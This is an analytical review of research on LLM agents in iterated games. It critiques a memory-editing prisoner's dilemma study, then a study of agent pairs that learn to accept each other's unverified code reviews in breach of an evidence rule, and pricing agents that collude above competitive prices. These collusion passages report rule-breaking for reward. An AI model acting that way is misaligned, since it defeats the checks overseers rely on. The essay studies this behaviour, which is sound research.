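On an account from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, having a belief means behaving in a way that others can best predict and explain by attributing that belief. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) apply a version of this account to the characters that language models play in conversation. They compare a character's mental states to a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a shape that moves across the grid, and tracking it makes predicting the cells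 far easier than calculating each one. Keeling and Street argue that attributing mental states to a character is similarly justified if it allows efficient, accurate and robust predictions.

Under this standard, not every program that retaliates has beliefs. We can already predict all of a grim-trigger machine's moves from its two states, so saying that it distrusts its opponent doesn't improve the prediction. Similarly, if an agent only continues its own pattern, we can predict its next move better from its past defections than from a supposed belief that the other player is hostile. But if it also refuses to lend that player money and warns others about them, attributing a belief to it becomes the simplest way to predict what it will do.

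In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers makes the more cautious claim that language models have quasi-beliefs. These are states that let us interpret a model as having beliefs, and the term leaves open whether they are real beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. But quasi-beliefs may be enough for predicting retaliation.

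Other philosophers look for evidence of belief inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat belief as an internal representation combined with dispositions to act. They find better evidence for the representations than for the dispositions. Herrmann and Levinstein, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, set four standards for a belief-like representation: it should usually be accurate, be logically consistent, be readable in the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does. For a belief about an opponent, the third standard would mean that the same method of reading "hostile" from the model works in both a trading game and the prisoner's dilemma.

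These standards are hard to meet. Levinstein and Herrmann used popular existing methods to train probes, which are simple predictors that read a quantity from a model's activations. The probes were meant to tell whether the model represents a statement as true, but they did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. A probe for hostility could fail similarly if it had learned to detect the word "defected" rather than anything about the player. Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" in the game-theory sense and state that it need not match the philosophical sense.

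### Whether the same believer is there in the next round

Even if an agent believes something about player B while choosing a move, that believer may no longer exist at the next move. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting partner people seem to meet in a chatbot conversation is an illusion. Keeling and Street quote his point that ten exchanges might run on ten copies of the model in ten data centres. Only the written record connects them, and Birch does not accept that connection as the right kind of psychological continuity. As Keeling and Street read the argument, it still allows that a model could have momentary mental states during a single calculation.

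Chalmers replies that we are talking to a thread, his term for a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and that this thread is the believer, rather than the model or a machine. The model has no single view of B, because it can play thousands of matches at once and may punish B in one while treating B as a stranger in another. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a thread to an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines but is still a real object that persists. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) prefers a narrower candidate, one model running one conversation, so switching models partway through would bring in a different mind.

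Keeling and Street also think the record can provide continuity. They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person continues through overlapping chains of cause and effect between mental states. For example, a forgotten childhood fear of heights can still make an adult avoid ledges. On their view, a character's mental states arise in the exchange between the user and the model, and the text carries them forward, even if several models take turns writing the replies.

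If the conversation record makes the agent in round 6 the same agent as in round 5, a full memory wipe removes that connection along with the evidence of betrayal. An agent that cooperates after the wipe might then be a new agent that B never cheated, rather than the old agent without its grudge.

Monoli and colleagues go further than any of these philosophers by arguing that agents have no beliefs because they form no durable representations. Birch requires durability for a lasting companion, but not for a momentary mental state. On the interpretive view, a belief has to last long enough to help predict behaviour, but it doesn't have to survive the deletion of the conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein worry about stability because a model's answers can change with the wording of a question, but a belief could stay the same across wordings and still last only for one call.

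Herrmann and Levinstein's standards set no minimum duration either. Zare applies them to emotions in language models in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), and requires continuity over time only for character, a stable set of dispositions that belongs to one agent. Suppose an agent works out from the log in every round that B is probably hostile, and acts on that. On the representational account, it can therefore have a belief about B in each round without keeping one between rounds.

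## The strategic amnesia experiment

Monoli and colleagues call retaliation stateless because of an experiment in which they removed betrayals from agents' records partway through a match. If an agent retaliates only because its record shows betrayals, it should cooperate again once they are removed. The agents kept defecting. Monoli and colleagues still concluded that the agents held no grudge. They attributed the continued defection to text the agents had written themselves, which the edit left in place. The data are compatible with this explanation, but the experiment did not test it. Most of the fall in cooperation they report after the edit comes from how they calculated their averages.

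### Forty-eight runs against a player that always defects

Each agent played 20 rounds with the standard payoffs against a scripted player that defected every time. The rounds were numbered 0 to 19 and the edit came at round 14, so each agent made 14 moves before it and six after. The models were GPT-4o mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview from Google.

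Every run included four versions of the game, or arms, which differed in what happened to the history at round 14:

- Control: the history stayed as it was.
- Defections removed: the program deleted the records of the opponent's defections.
- Last three rounds: the program showed only the three most recent rounds.
- Last seven rounds: the program showed only the seven most recent rounds.

Two other settings applied to the whole match. The prompt contained the history of play only when memory was on. With reflection on, the agent also wrote a comment on its play, which the program gave back to the agent in later rounds.

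Monoli and colleagues analysed 3,840 records from 192 games (48 runs with four arms each), with 20 moves per game. The number of games matters more than the number of records, because an agent that defects in one round usually defects in the next, so moves within a game are not independent. This weakens their argument that, with so many records, the fall in cooperation cannot be chance alone. Each arm has 48 games, 24 with memory on and 24 with memory off. If one agent in either group had cooperated instead of defecting in all of the last six rounds, its group's average cooperation over those rounds would have risen by 4.2 percentage points.

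### What Monoli and colleagues found

Cooperation averaged 25.6 percent before the edit and 20.1 percent after it. The table lists the rates for each arm, then the changes in percentage points.

| Arm | Before | After | Change, all games | Memory on | Memory off | Reflection on | Reflection off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 | −7.84 | −2.88 |
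| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 | −9.33 | −0.79 |
| Last three rounds | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 | −5.56 | −3.17 |
| Last seven rounds | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 | −10.32 | −3.77 |

The models differed far more than the arms did:

| Model | Before | After | Change, reflection on | Change, reflection off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.7% | 38.2% | −10.22 | −4.76 |
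| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 43.3% | 36.5% | −11.51 | −2.18 |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 5.9% | −6.25 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 4.3% | 0.0% | −5.06 | −3.57 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that retaliation is stateless. In their view, the agent keeps defecting because its own earlier text makes defection the most likely continuation, not because it holds a grudge or has some other hostile disposition. They also conclude that editing the history never restores cooperation. They argue that reflection works as an anchor, since cooperation fell by 8.26 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.65 among those that did not.

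### Cooperation also fell where nobody edited anything

Cooperation fell by 5.36 points in the control arm, where the edit cannot have been the cause, and by less than that in two of the three edited arms. Among agents with memory on, it fell most in the control arm, by 10.02 points. Monoli and colleagues take the large falls in this group as a sign that agents with memory are especially sensitive to the edit, but going by the figures alone, each edit seems to have made the fall smaller.

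They don't establish that either. With memory off there was no history to edit, so the four arms were in effect the same experiment run four times, yet the falls ranged from 0.69 to 5.95 points. Chance alone therefore produced a spread of 5.3 points between groups of 24 games, almost as much as the 5.9 points between the arms with memory on.

The effects of the two shortened histories were also in an unexpected order. Monoli and colleagues report that cooperation fell most steeply with the seven-round window, which they describe as the most aggressive deletion. But that window kept seven of the 14 rounds, whereas the other kept only three. If losing history reduced cooperation, the three-round window should have had the larger effect.

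### How the opening round inflates the "before" average

All the agents with memory on cooperated in round 0, before anyone had betrayed them, but almost none did in round 1. Only the average before the edit includes a round like round 0.

Leaving out round 0 removes most of the fall in cooperation after the edit. The 96 games with memory on contain 96 × 14 = 1,344 moves before the edit, and a cooperation rate of 16.8 percent means about 226 of them were cooperative. Of these, 96 came in round 0. Without that round, the rate before the edit is about 130 out of 1,248, or 10.4 percent. The rate after the edit was about 9.2 percent, so the fall shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.2.

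The same correction applies to other results:

| Measure | Before, all 14 rounds | Before, without round 0 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, memory on | 16.8% | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| Cooperation, all games | 25.6% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Chance that an agent that has just cooperated does so again | 60% | about 70% | 71% |

Monoli and colleagues interpret the rise in the last row, from 60 to 71 percent, as a sign that the edit polarised the agents and made the few cooperators more committed. Excluding the 96 agents that cooperated in round 0, nearly all of which defected in round 1, removes almost all of the rise.

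In the arm with defections removed, leaving out round 0 turns the 4.17-point fall in cooperation into a rise of about two points. With memory on, cooperation in rounds 1 to 13 averaged between 4 and 17 percent, depending on the arm, so round 0 had added six to seven points to each "before" figure. The rise is only about three moves out of 144, so it is no evidence of recovery, but it does mean that cooperation did not fall in every arm.

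Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the clearest case. Monoli and colleagues report that its cooperation collapsed to zero after the edit, in a "complete and irreversible defection lock". With reflection off, the model cooperated in only 12 of its 336 moves (3.57 percent) before the edit. It played 12 of those games with memory on and cooperated in round 0 of each. Those opening moves account for all of its cooperation, so it had already defected for 13 rounds in a row when the edit came.

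Averages over whole phases can hide a brief effect, but cooperation barely changed between the rounds on either side of the edit. The counts that Monoli and colleagues publish imply that 38 of the 192 agents cooperated in round 13 and 36 in round 14.

### A retaliation rate that measures something else

Monoli and colleagues also report that the probability of defection after a defection was 0.917 before the edit and 0.929 after it. They describe this as the chance that an agent retaliates after seeing the opponent defect. But the opponent never cooperated, and the same calculation includes 650 cases before the edit in which the previous move was cooperation, so the previous move must be the agent's own.

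The figure of 0.917 then means that an agent that had just defected usually defected again. Monoli and colleagues use "forgiveness" to mean how often an agent returned to cooperation after its own defection, which was 8.3 percent of the time before the edit and 7.1 percent after it. An agent could keep defecting because it distrusts the opponent, is continuing its own pattern, or has worked out that defection has a higher payoff. In half of these games, the agent also had memory off and received no record of any betrayal it could have been punishing.

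Every round from round 1 onwards followed a defection by the opponent, so the share of agents that defected after an opponent's defection is the same as the overall defection rate. It was 78 percent before the edit and 80 percent after it.

### What the edits left in the prompt

Shortening the history could not remove the evidence of betrayal, because the opponent had defected in every round of any three- or seven-round window. Three defections in a row are enough to justify retaliation by a player that estimates its opponent's type. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a reasoning model saw only the last ten rounds of each game and still readily recognised a player that always defects. As mutual defections filled the log, the model also increasingly mistook tit-for-tat players for ones that always defect. An agent's own retaliation can therefore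 make its opponent look more hostile in a short record than it is.

Defection is also the best reply to this opponent, since it earns 1 point per round and cooperation earns 0. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used the same kind of opponent to test how much history a model needs to play sensibly, and by that standard an agent that keeps defecting is playing well. An opponent that began to cooperate at round 14 would have made a better test, because continued retaliation would then have gone against the recent evidence.

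Only the arm with defections removed took away the evidence against the opponent, and the opponent defected again in round 14. The agent could see that defection in round 15 unless the program kept deleting defections. A single defection at the start of the match had been enough to end almost all cooperation, so even an agent that the edit had completely reset might have cooperated only once. If every agent had cooperated in round 14 and then in 10 percent of the remaining rounds, the average cooperation rate after the edit would have been 25 percent.

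A reset on that scale did not happen. Of the 36 agents that cooperated in round 14, about 24 must have come from the games with neither history nor reflections, where cooperation stayed at 50 percent. That leaves about 12 for all the other groups, including the 24 agents that had memory turned on and whose opponent's defections had just been removed from the record. At most half of those 24 could have resumed cooperating, and only if nobody in the other groups cooperated. Monoli and colleagues are therefore right that this edit did not generally restore cooperation.

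### Why a failure to recover does not rule out a grudge

Monoli and colleagues write that the failure to restore cooperation "conclusively demonstrates" that agents form no durable representation of their opponents. The result doesn't support that conclusion. A grudge is hostility that outlasts the record of the offence, so an agent with a grudge would also have kept defecting after the edit. A return to cooperation would have been good evidence against a grudge. Their introduction describes the result as a "consolidated behavioral state that persists beyond the availability of its basis", which is close to a definition of a grudge.

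To rule out a grudge, they need the claim that the agents' own text sustained the defection. This is plausible, because that text was still in the prompt. But no arm removed it, and Monoli and colleagues themselves list its removal as a task for future research. (*Sticky Collusion* used such a full wipe, though on agents that had learned to collude.)

As evidence for the mechanism, they cite a paper called *Self-generated token bias in language models*, which they say shows that models pay disproportionate attention to their own recent output. The preprint number they give belongs to *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), which is a mathematical paper about extremely deep neural networks and does not support the claim.

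The agents with memory off provide better evidence for statelessness. Monoli and colleagues found no clear trend in these agents' cooperation, which varied between 25 and 42 percent, even though the scripted player betrayed them 20 times in a row. With reflection also off, cooperation was exactly 50 percent both before and after round 14. If anything besides the prompt had carried information about the betrayals from one request to the next, cooperation should have declined. This result fits OpenAI's description of its service. However, it is a limited test of whether agents hold grudges, because these agents never had a record of the betrayals.

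The memory setting also seems to have changed more than the history. No agent had any history in round 0, so the setting should have made no difference. Yet every agent with memory on cooperated, while at most about half of those with memory off did. Something else in the prompts probably differed, perhaps a sentence about earlier rounds. Monoli and colleagues treat the 34 to 50 percent cooperation rate with memory off as the natural rate to which an agent should return when its evidence is gone, but in their own data, agents with memory on and an empty record cooperated 100 percent of the time.

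### Reflections as a carrier of hostility

Monoli and colleagues call the reflection result their most consequential finding. They report that a typical reflection stated that "the opponent has defected consistently, so I must protect myself by defecting". Such a sentence could sustain retaliation after the log of moves is gone, but because it repeats the evidence, an agent that acts on it does not yet hold a grudge.

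The size of the effect is less certain. Overall, agents with reflection on lost 5.61 points more than agents with reflection off. The gap was 4.96 points in the control arm, where the reflections never conflicted with an edited history, and averaged 5.83 points in the three edited arms. Less than one point of the gap can therefore be due to agents continuing to rely on their reflections after an edit, and with groups this small, a difference of that size can't be distinguished from chance.

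A smaller fall in cooperation also doesn't show better recovery when agents were barely cooperating before the edit. In the arm with the seven-round window, agents without reflections made 99 cooperative moves before the edit and 37 after it. (Monoli and colleagues attribute the underlying percentages to the three-round window in their text, but their tables show that the percentages belong to the seven-round window.) If the half of these agents with memory off cooperated 50 percent of the time here too, they made 84 of the 99 moves and 36 of the 37. The 12 agents with memory on would then have made the other 15 moves before the edit, 12 of them in round 0, and only one after it.

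So the log was enough for these agents to defect almost every time, even without reflections. By the same calculation, the 12 agents in this arm that had both the log and reflections cooperated at least 11 times in rounds 1 to 13, compared with three times for those that had only the log. Reflection does not seem to have made these agents more hostile.

Reflections had a much larger effect on agents with memory off. These agents cooperated 50 percent of the time without reflections. With reflections, they cooperated about 18.7 percent of the time before round 14 and 12.2 percent from then on. Distrust of the opponent probably doesn't explain the drop. A diagram of the experiment shows the agent producing its move and its reflection in the same answer, before the result of the round is known, so an agent with memory off would have had no betrayal to write about unless the prompt revealed one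 some other way, such as through the score. The agent may instead have reasoned that defection scores higher whatever the other player does, and then reread that conclusion in every later round.

Reflections can also support cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play games in which they could gossip about one another. Cooperative agents wrote about reputation and long-term gains, while uncooperative ones wrote about immediate payoffs. Keeping reflections in memory helped some weaker models cooperate, though it was not the main cause of cooperation.

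### How strongly a model's own words bind it

Experiments outside game theory have better isolated the effect of a model's own words. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told it what another model supposedly thought and asked for a final answer. In one condition the model could see its first answer, and in the other the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Everything else that might affect the decision stayed nearly the same.

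The model changed its first answer in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the figures were 39.2 and 85 percent. Seeing the answer gave the model no evidence about the city, but made it much less likely to change its answer. An agent that reads its own judgment of an opponent could well resist new evidence in the same way.

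A model can reject an answer that appears to be its own when the evidence against it is plain, so it was not simply copying itself. In a further test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair, and Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It switched from the displayed answer in 74.5 percent of these cases, compared with 8.8 percent when it saw its real answer.

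Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, found a similar bias towards a model's own actions. They gave models useless search results and tested whether the models would abandon the search. Most models did roughly 15 to 30 percent better when the results appeared as outside information than when the conversation showed the model running the search itself. This supports Monoli and colleagues' general idea that an agent's record of its own behaviour, including the defections that remain in its log, affects its next decision.

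Models do not always keep an earlier conclusion, though. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, had ten models choose a candidate who had priority, then withdrew the priority. In some cases the same candidate was still the right choice because they had the highest score. The models kept that answer only 46.7 percent of the time, although it was still in the conversation. When the right answer had changed, they were correct 93.1 percent of the time.

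The difference may come from how the evidence was removed. Park and colleagues told the models that they were withdrawing a fact, which may have suggested that the conclusion was also wrong. Monoli and colleagues changed the history while the reflections still described the betrayals, so an agent had no reason to think that anyone had withdrawn the accusation.

The form of a written verdict also affects how long it lasts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a summary of the totals, and then measured how far new tosses shifted the models' estimates. For an ideal reasoner, both forms should count for as much as 64 new tosses. Depending on the model, the list counted for 20 to 53 tosses and the summary for 9 to 151. A reflection that sums up 14 betrayals might therefore outweigh a long run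 of later cooperation in one model but be outweighed after a few rounds in another.

### The group that matters most

The experiment's closest test of whether agents keep retaliating without evidence of betrayal is the group with memory on, reflection off and the defections removed. These agents had seen 14 betrayals, but the edit deleted the record of them, and the agents had no reflections to remind them. Monoli and colleagues report no separate result for this group.

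The paper's other figures allow an estimate for the agents with memory on and reflection off. Cooperation fell by 0.79 points across all 24 agents with reflection off in this arm. Half of them had memory off, and if those agents stayed at 50 percent, cooperation among the 12 with memory on fell by about 1.6 points. With round 0 left out, that fall becomes a rise of about five points, or roughly four more cooperative moves than expected among their 72 moves after the edit. If all 12 had returned to their opening behaviour in round 14, they would have made at least 12 cooperative moves in that round alone.

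A few of these agents may therefore have started over while most kept defecting, but three games per model are too few to conclude more than that. The agents that kept defecting may still have been responding to text, since their own 13 or so defections could have remained in the log and would have made little sense against a cooperative opponent. Monoli and colleagues have published their code, so another team could run this group for hundreds of games, delete the agents' own moves as well, and compare round 14 with round 0.

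## Wiping memory and replacing the partner after collusion has formed

The amnesia experiment left the agents' own text in place, and its opponent gave even an agent with no memory a good reason to defect. Joshua Adrian Cahyono avoided both problems in *Sticky Collusion*. In this study, two agents learn to approve each other's work in breach of a rule. Like the retaliation, this behaviour continues after the reason for it has gone. Cahyono deleted the agents' memory, in whole and in part, to find out what sustains the collusion.

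### A rule the agents cannot follow

The game comes from *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents, Alice and Bob, play a series of episodes. In each one, they receive different short Python functions, test them, and record whether they contain a bug. They then send each other two messages of at most 200 characters, and each decides whether to accept or reject the other's work.

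Under the rule, an agent may accept the other's answer only on the basis of the other's complete log of its testing. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit into the messages, so an agent can obey the rule only by rejecting. But accepting usually earns more points, because the answers are usually right and an agent earns 10 points if its verdict is correct. It earns another 10 if the other agent judges its work correctly.

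In the first episode of one saved game, Bob reported that a password checker wrongly refused passwords of exactly eight characters, and said the full log was too long to send. Both agents then reached the wrong verdict, evidently by rejecting correct work, and earned nothing. The program showed them the result and prompted each to write a private reflection. After a few such episodes, most pairs start to accept summaries. *Sticky Collusion* calls an episode collusive when both agents accept, and reports that Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94 percent of runs across ten models. "Collusion" is a strong word for approving work that is usually correct, but the agents do break an explicit rule about evidence.

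### Resuming one history under different changes

Cahyono ran the game with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6-Luna. Each model played both Alice and Bob. Once a pair had approved each other's work in two episodes, the program saved the whole transcript. It then resumed that transcript many times, making one change each time. Most continuations lasted five episodes.

The study used 45 saved histories, 15 from each model, and had 1,325 runs including controls. Continuations of the same history share the same past, so a difference between them cannot come from how the pair began to collude. In the amnesia study, by contrast, the arms were separate games that had already diverged before the edit.

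As a baseline, Cahyono also had 15 new pairs of each model play ten episodes without any reward, and the partners never approved each other's work in those 450 episodes. A pair that does so after the reward stops must therefore have kept something from the rewarded period. The baseline applies only without the reward, because new agents learn to approve once approval is rewarded. All the new DeepSeek pairs learned this within five episodes.

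### What ended the approvals

The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted after each change. In the last four rows, the reward also stopped without announcement.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
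| Fine of 10 points per acceptance, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Old messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Both agents' entire memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agents that the reward had stopped made little difference to DeepSeek and Gemini. One Gemini agent wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted. GPT-6-Luna approved less often when told, but only in 8 of its 15 histories, so the drop could be due to chance. It still had instructions to maximise its reward, which might explain why it kept approving. But when Cahyono removed that instruction, the approval rate was 59 percent, almost the same as before.

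The full wipe ended the approvals in all 45 histories, with no mutual approval in 221 episodes. The approvals therefore depended on the agents' text, and the models retained nothing elsewhere that could restart them. Monoli and colleagues needed a result like this to support their explanation of retaliation.

### Which part of the record each model used

Cahyono also deleted one part of the record at a time: the messages, the private reflections, or the reasons the agents had given for their verdicts. Across three models, this made nine cases, and the approvals ended in only one.

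That case was GPT-6-Luna without its old messages. It also accepted much less often without the reasons for its past verdicts, but deleting only the reflections had little effect. When Cahyono deleted both the reflections and the reasons but left the messages, its acceptance rate fell to 3 percent. GPT-6-Luna therefore needed both the old messages and some written account of how it had judged them.

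Gemini's 45 percent without messages combines two groups of histories. In five histories, the agents had openly agreed to accept each other's work. One agent had proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". After the program deleted the messages, these five pairs still approved each other in 96 percent of episodes. In the other ten histories, the agents had never made an agreement, and the rate fell to 22 percent. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated their agreement elsewhere, for example in the reasons for their verdicts, where it would have survived the deletion.

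DeepSeek approved almost everything as long as any two of the three parts remained. It may have found enough support in each part, or it may have used something that none of these deletions removed, such as the verdicts themselves. The approval rate was too close to 100 percent to distinguish between these explanations.

These results also help to interpret the amnesia study. Monoli and colleagues attributed the continued retaliation to reflections, but the agents here mostly kept up their behaviour without reflections. A full wipe always changed the behaviour, while most partial deletions did not. An agent that keeps defecting after someone edits its log may well have enough information in its remaining text to do so.

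### What happened as rewarded episodes dropped out of view

A pilot with five of GPT-6-Luna's histories varied how many past episodes the agents could see once the reward had stopped. Pairs that saw the full transcript approved each other's work in 18 of the first 25 episodes and 18 of the next 25. Pairs that saw only the last five episodes did so in 6 of the first 25 and none of the next 25. Pairs that saw only the last two stopped approving each other's work immediately, although those two episodes included a rewarded mutual approval.

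The window moved forward as play continued, so the rewarded episodes gradually dropped out of it. From the fifth episode after the rewards stopped, agents with a five-episode window could see at most one rewarded episode, and they rejected all 60 pieces of work they judged. Cahyono concludes that the behaviour depends on memory of the rewarded period, and that later unrewarded approvals are not enough to sustain it.

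This counts against the idea that agents merely continue the pattern of their own past moves, but less strongly than it seems. Only three of the five pairs approved each other's work in the first episode after the stop, two in the second and one in the third. By the fifth episode, the window therefore also contained many rejections, so an agent continuing its pattern might have rejected too. A better test would fill the window with only unrewarded approvals.

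### Whether the remaining agent trusts its partner

To replace a partner, Cahyono deleted one agent's memory and left the other's intact. With the reward stopped, the newcomer rejected all the work it judged, in every model. The remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's unverified work in 73 percent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 percent for DeepSeek and 56 percent for Gemini.

These figures alone do not show whether the agent trusted its old partner in particular. The newcomer had the same name, and nobody told the remaining agent about the change, so an agent that firmly believed Bob does careful work would also have kept accepting.

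Cahyono therefore repeated the replacement with GPT-6-Luna, this time telling the agent that Bob was new and had no memory of their earlier episodes. The agent accepted 106 of 146 pieces of work, compared with 107 of 146 without the notice, and none of its stated reasons mentioned the replacement. Either the partner's identity made no difference or the agent failed to take in the notice. Asking a copy of the agent who Bob was would have distinguished the two. Nobody has run the version with the notice on DeepSeek or Gemini.

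Cahyono argues that a colluding agent has come to accept summaries as sufficient proof from any partner. A further pilot with ten GPT-6-Luna histories supports this view. When the program blocked all messages in one test, colluding agents accepted only 4 of 60 pieces of work, compared with 50 of 60 in another test with the channel open. If they had simply trusted their partner, they would have needed less evidence.

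The agents also showed little loyalty. In one test, Bob sent a scripted message admitting that the work might be wrong and asking Alice to return an earlier favour by accepting it. Alice accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 such cases. In another test, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived. The agent's partner lost 10 points if it truthfully answered "no". All 60 answers were truthful.

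The partner still had some influence on how much work the agents accepted. GPT-6-Luna accepted 88 percent when paired with its old partner and 73 percent with the newcomer, and Gemini's rate fell from 100 to 56 percent. The agents no longer learned each other's verdicts after the reward stopped, so the newcomer presumably influenced them through its messages.

GPT-6-Luna seems to have kept a standard of evidence that it applied to whoever its partner was, rather than trust in a particular player, which would be the friendly counterpart of a grudge. The study shows that a written record can sustain a disposition after the reward for it has gone, but it is weak evidence on whether agents keep lasting beliefs about opponents. A log of betrayals might work differently, since it describes what one player did.

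Memory can also carry an agent's social habits. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let fifty agents with fixed personas and self-written memories choose whom to contact. Most pairs soon stopped talking, but a few continued. When the researchers swapped memories between agents, the recipients' behaviour moved about 60 percent of the way towards the donors'.

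Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times from the same starting point, with no memory carried over between runs. Some pairs formed again more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would predict, so two agents can be drawn to each other repeatedly without remembering anything. This is a problem for tests that bring an old partner, B, back after a wipe. If the agent treats B differently from a stranger, the cause may be how B writes or plays now. To rule this out, an experimenter should also measure how an agent that has never met B treats B.

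### Replacement while the reward continues

If the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to accept, and the pair began to collude again. The table shows the number of runs in which a pair approved each other's work at least twice within five episodes of the change.

| Model | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
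| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion returned sooner mainly because one of the two agents was already accepting. That agent need not have persuaded the newcomer. GPT-6-Luna's remaining agents accepted 75 percent of the time and its newcomers 40 percent. If they had decided independently, both would have accepted in 30 percent of episodes, and the actual figure was 33 percent. In pairs where both agents were new, each accepted 31 percent of the time. Independent decisions would have led both to accept in 10 percent of episodes, and the actual figure was 12 percent.

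Gemini is a possible exception. Its newcomers accepted 49 percent of the time when paired with a colluding agent, compared with 22 percent for agents in entirely new pairs. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different model, and how quickly it returned depended largely on how readily that model learned to accept.

### Two checks against mere repetition

An agent might keep accepting only because its transcript is full of acceptances. Cahyono tested this by cutting each history just before the first mutual approval, which left mostly rejections, and announcing that a summary was now sufficient evidence. An agent that only repeated its past behaviour would have kept rejecting. GPT-6-Luna accepted in 29 of its first 30 verdicts, DeepSeek in 30 of 30 and Gemini in 29 of 30.

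This inertia control rules out blind repetition, but it is fairly easy to pass. The earlier rejections had mostly lost the agents points, so both the new rule and their experience gave them reason to change. DeepSeek's shortened histories contained only about two rejections on average, too few to show much of a habit. An agent could pass this test and still tend to repeat moves that had worked well.

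For the other check, Cahyono restored the agents' ability to follow the rule. The program notified colluding agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted none of 45 faulty pieces of work, and Gemini accepted 2 of 45. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. An agent that automatically wrote "accept" would have approved every faulty piece.

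After the channel was repaired, the colluding agents still read and weighed evidence when they had it. Because the full log arrived, the test doesn't show whether they would have gone back to accepting summaries if Bob had sent only a summary. Still, both checks are consistent with the agents having relaxed their standard of evidence when a summary was all they could get.

### How far the result extends

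All the main results come from one game about checking code. A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories used a different task, in which the agents answered questions from a database. When the reward stopped without notice, they again kept approving each other's work in 12 of 25 episodes. After a replacement, the remaining agent accepted half of the newcomer's work. But when the program told the agents that the reward had stopped, they approved each other's work in only 1 of 25 episodes. The 56 percent rate in the code-checking game may therefore depend heavily on the task, at least for this model.

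The agents also had their full transcript in every prompt. An agent that works from summaries or retrieves only some of its notes might lose the behaviour sooner, or it might keep the conclusion but lose the rule. Cahyono saved only histories in which collusion formed within ten rewarded episodes. Pairs that took longer might give it up more easily, so the reported rates may be too high.

DeepSeek and Gemini often approved each other's work in nearly every episode. Rates this high can hide a weakened tendency, because an agent that has become somewhat less inclined to accept may still accept every time. GPT-6-Luna's results are therefore more informative about the effects of partial deletions, but they also show that the models differ too much for one to represent the others.

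Cahyono tried to extend the method to markets but found no comparable baseline. In one pilot, two firms run by GPT-6-Luna set prices repeatedly in each of five markets, and three of the markets reached collusive prices. When both firms stayed, prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 later periods. When a fresh agent replaced one firm, prices were in that range in only 9 of 30. The lower count is not evidence that collusion ended, because the new firms opened with prices above what a monopolist would charge, and replacement moved prices out of the range by raising them.

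### Pricing agents with different kinds of rivals

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pricing by varying the rival from the start. Their sellers were language-model agents that set prices for up to 1,000 periods. Each prompt contained up to 100 past rounds and the seller's latest plan. "Patient" sellers were told to value future profits almost as much as present ones, while "myopic" sellers were told to value only the current period.

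The researchers ran each combination ten times and compared prices with the competitive level of about $1.47. Except where noted in the table, all sellers were patient and used the same 32-billion-parameter model.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic | 10% |
| Two, but only one sees the other's past prices | 7% |
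| One and a trial-and-error program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One and a trial-and-error program that is still learning | 8% |
| One and a smaller model with 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Prices never settled with five sellers or against the trial-and-error programs. The figures for those cases are the lowest price in the final period, so they somewhat understate the average.

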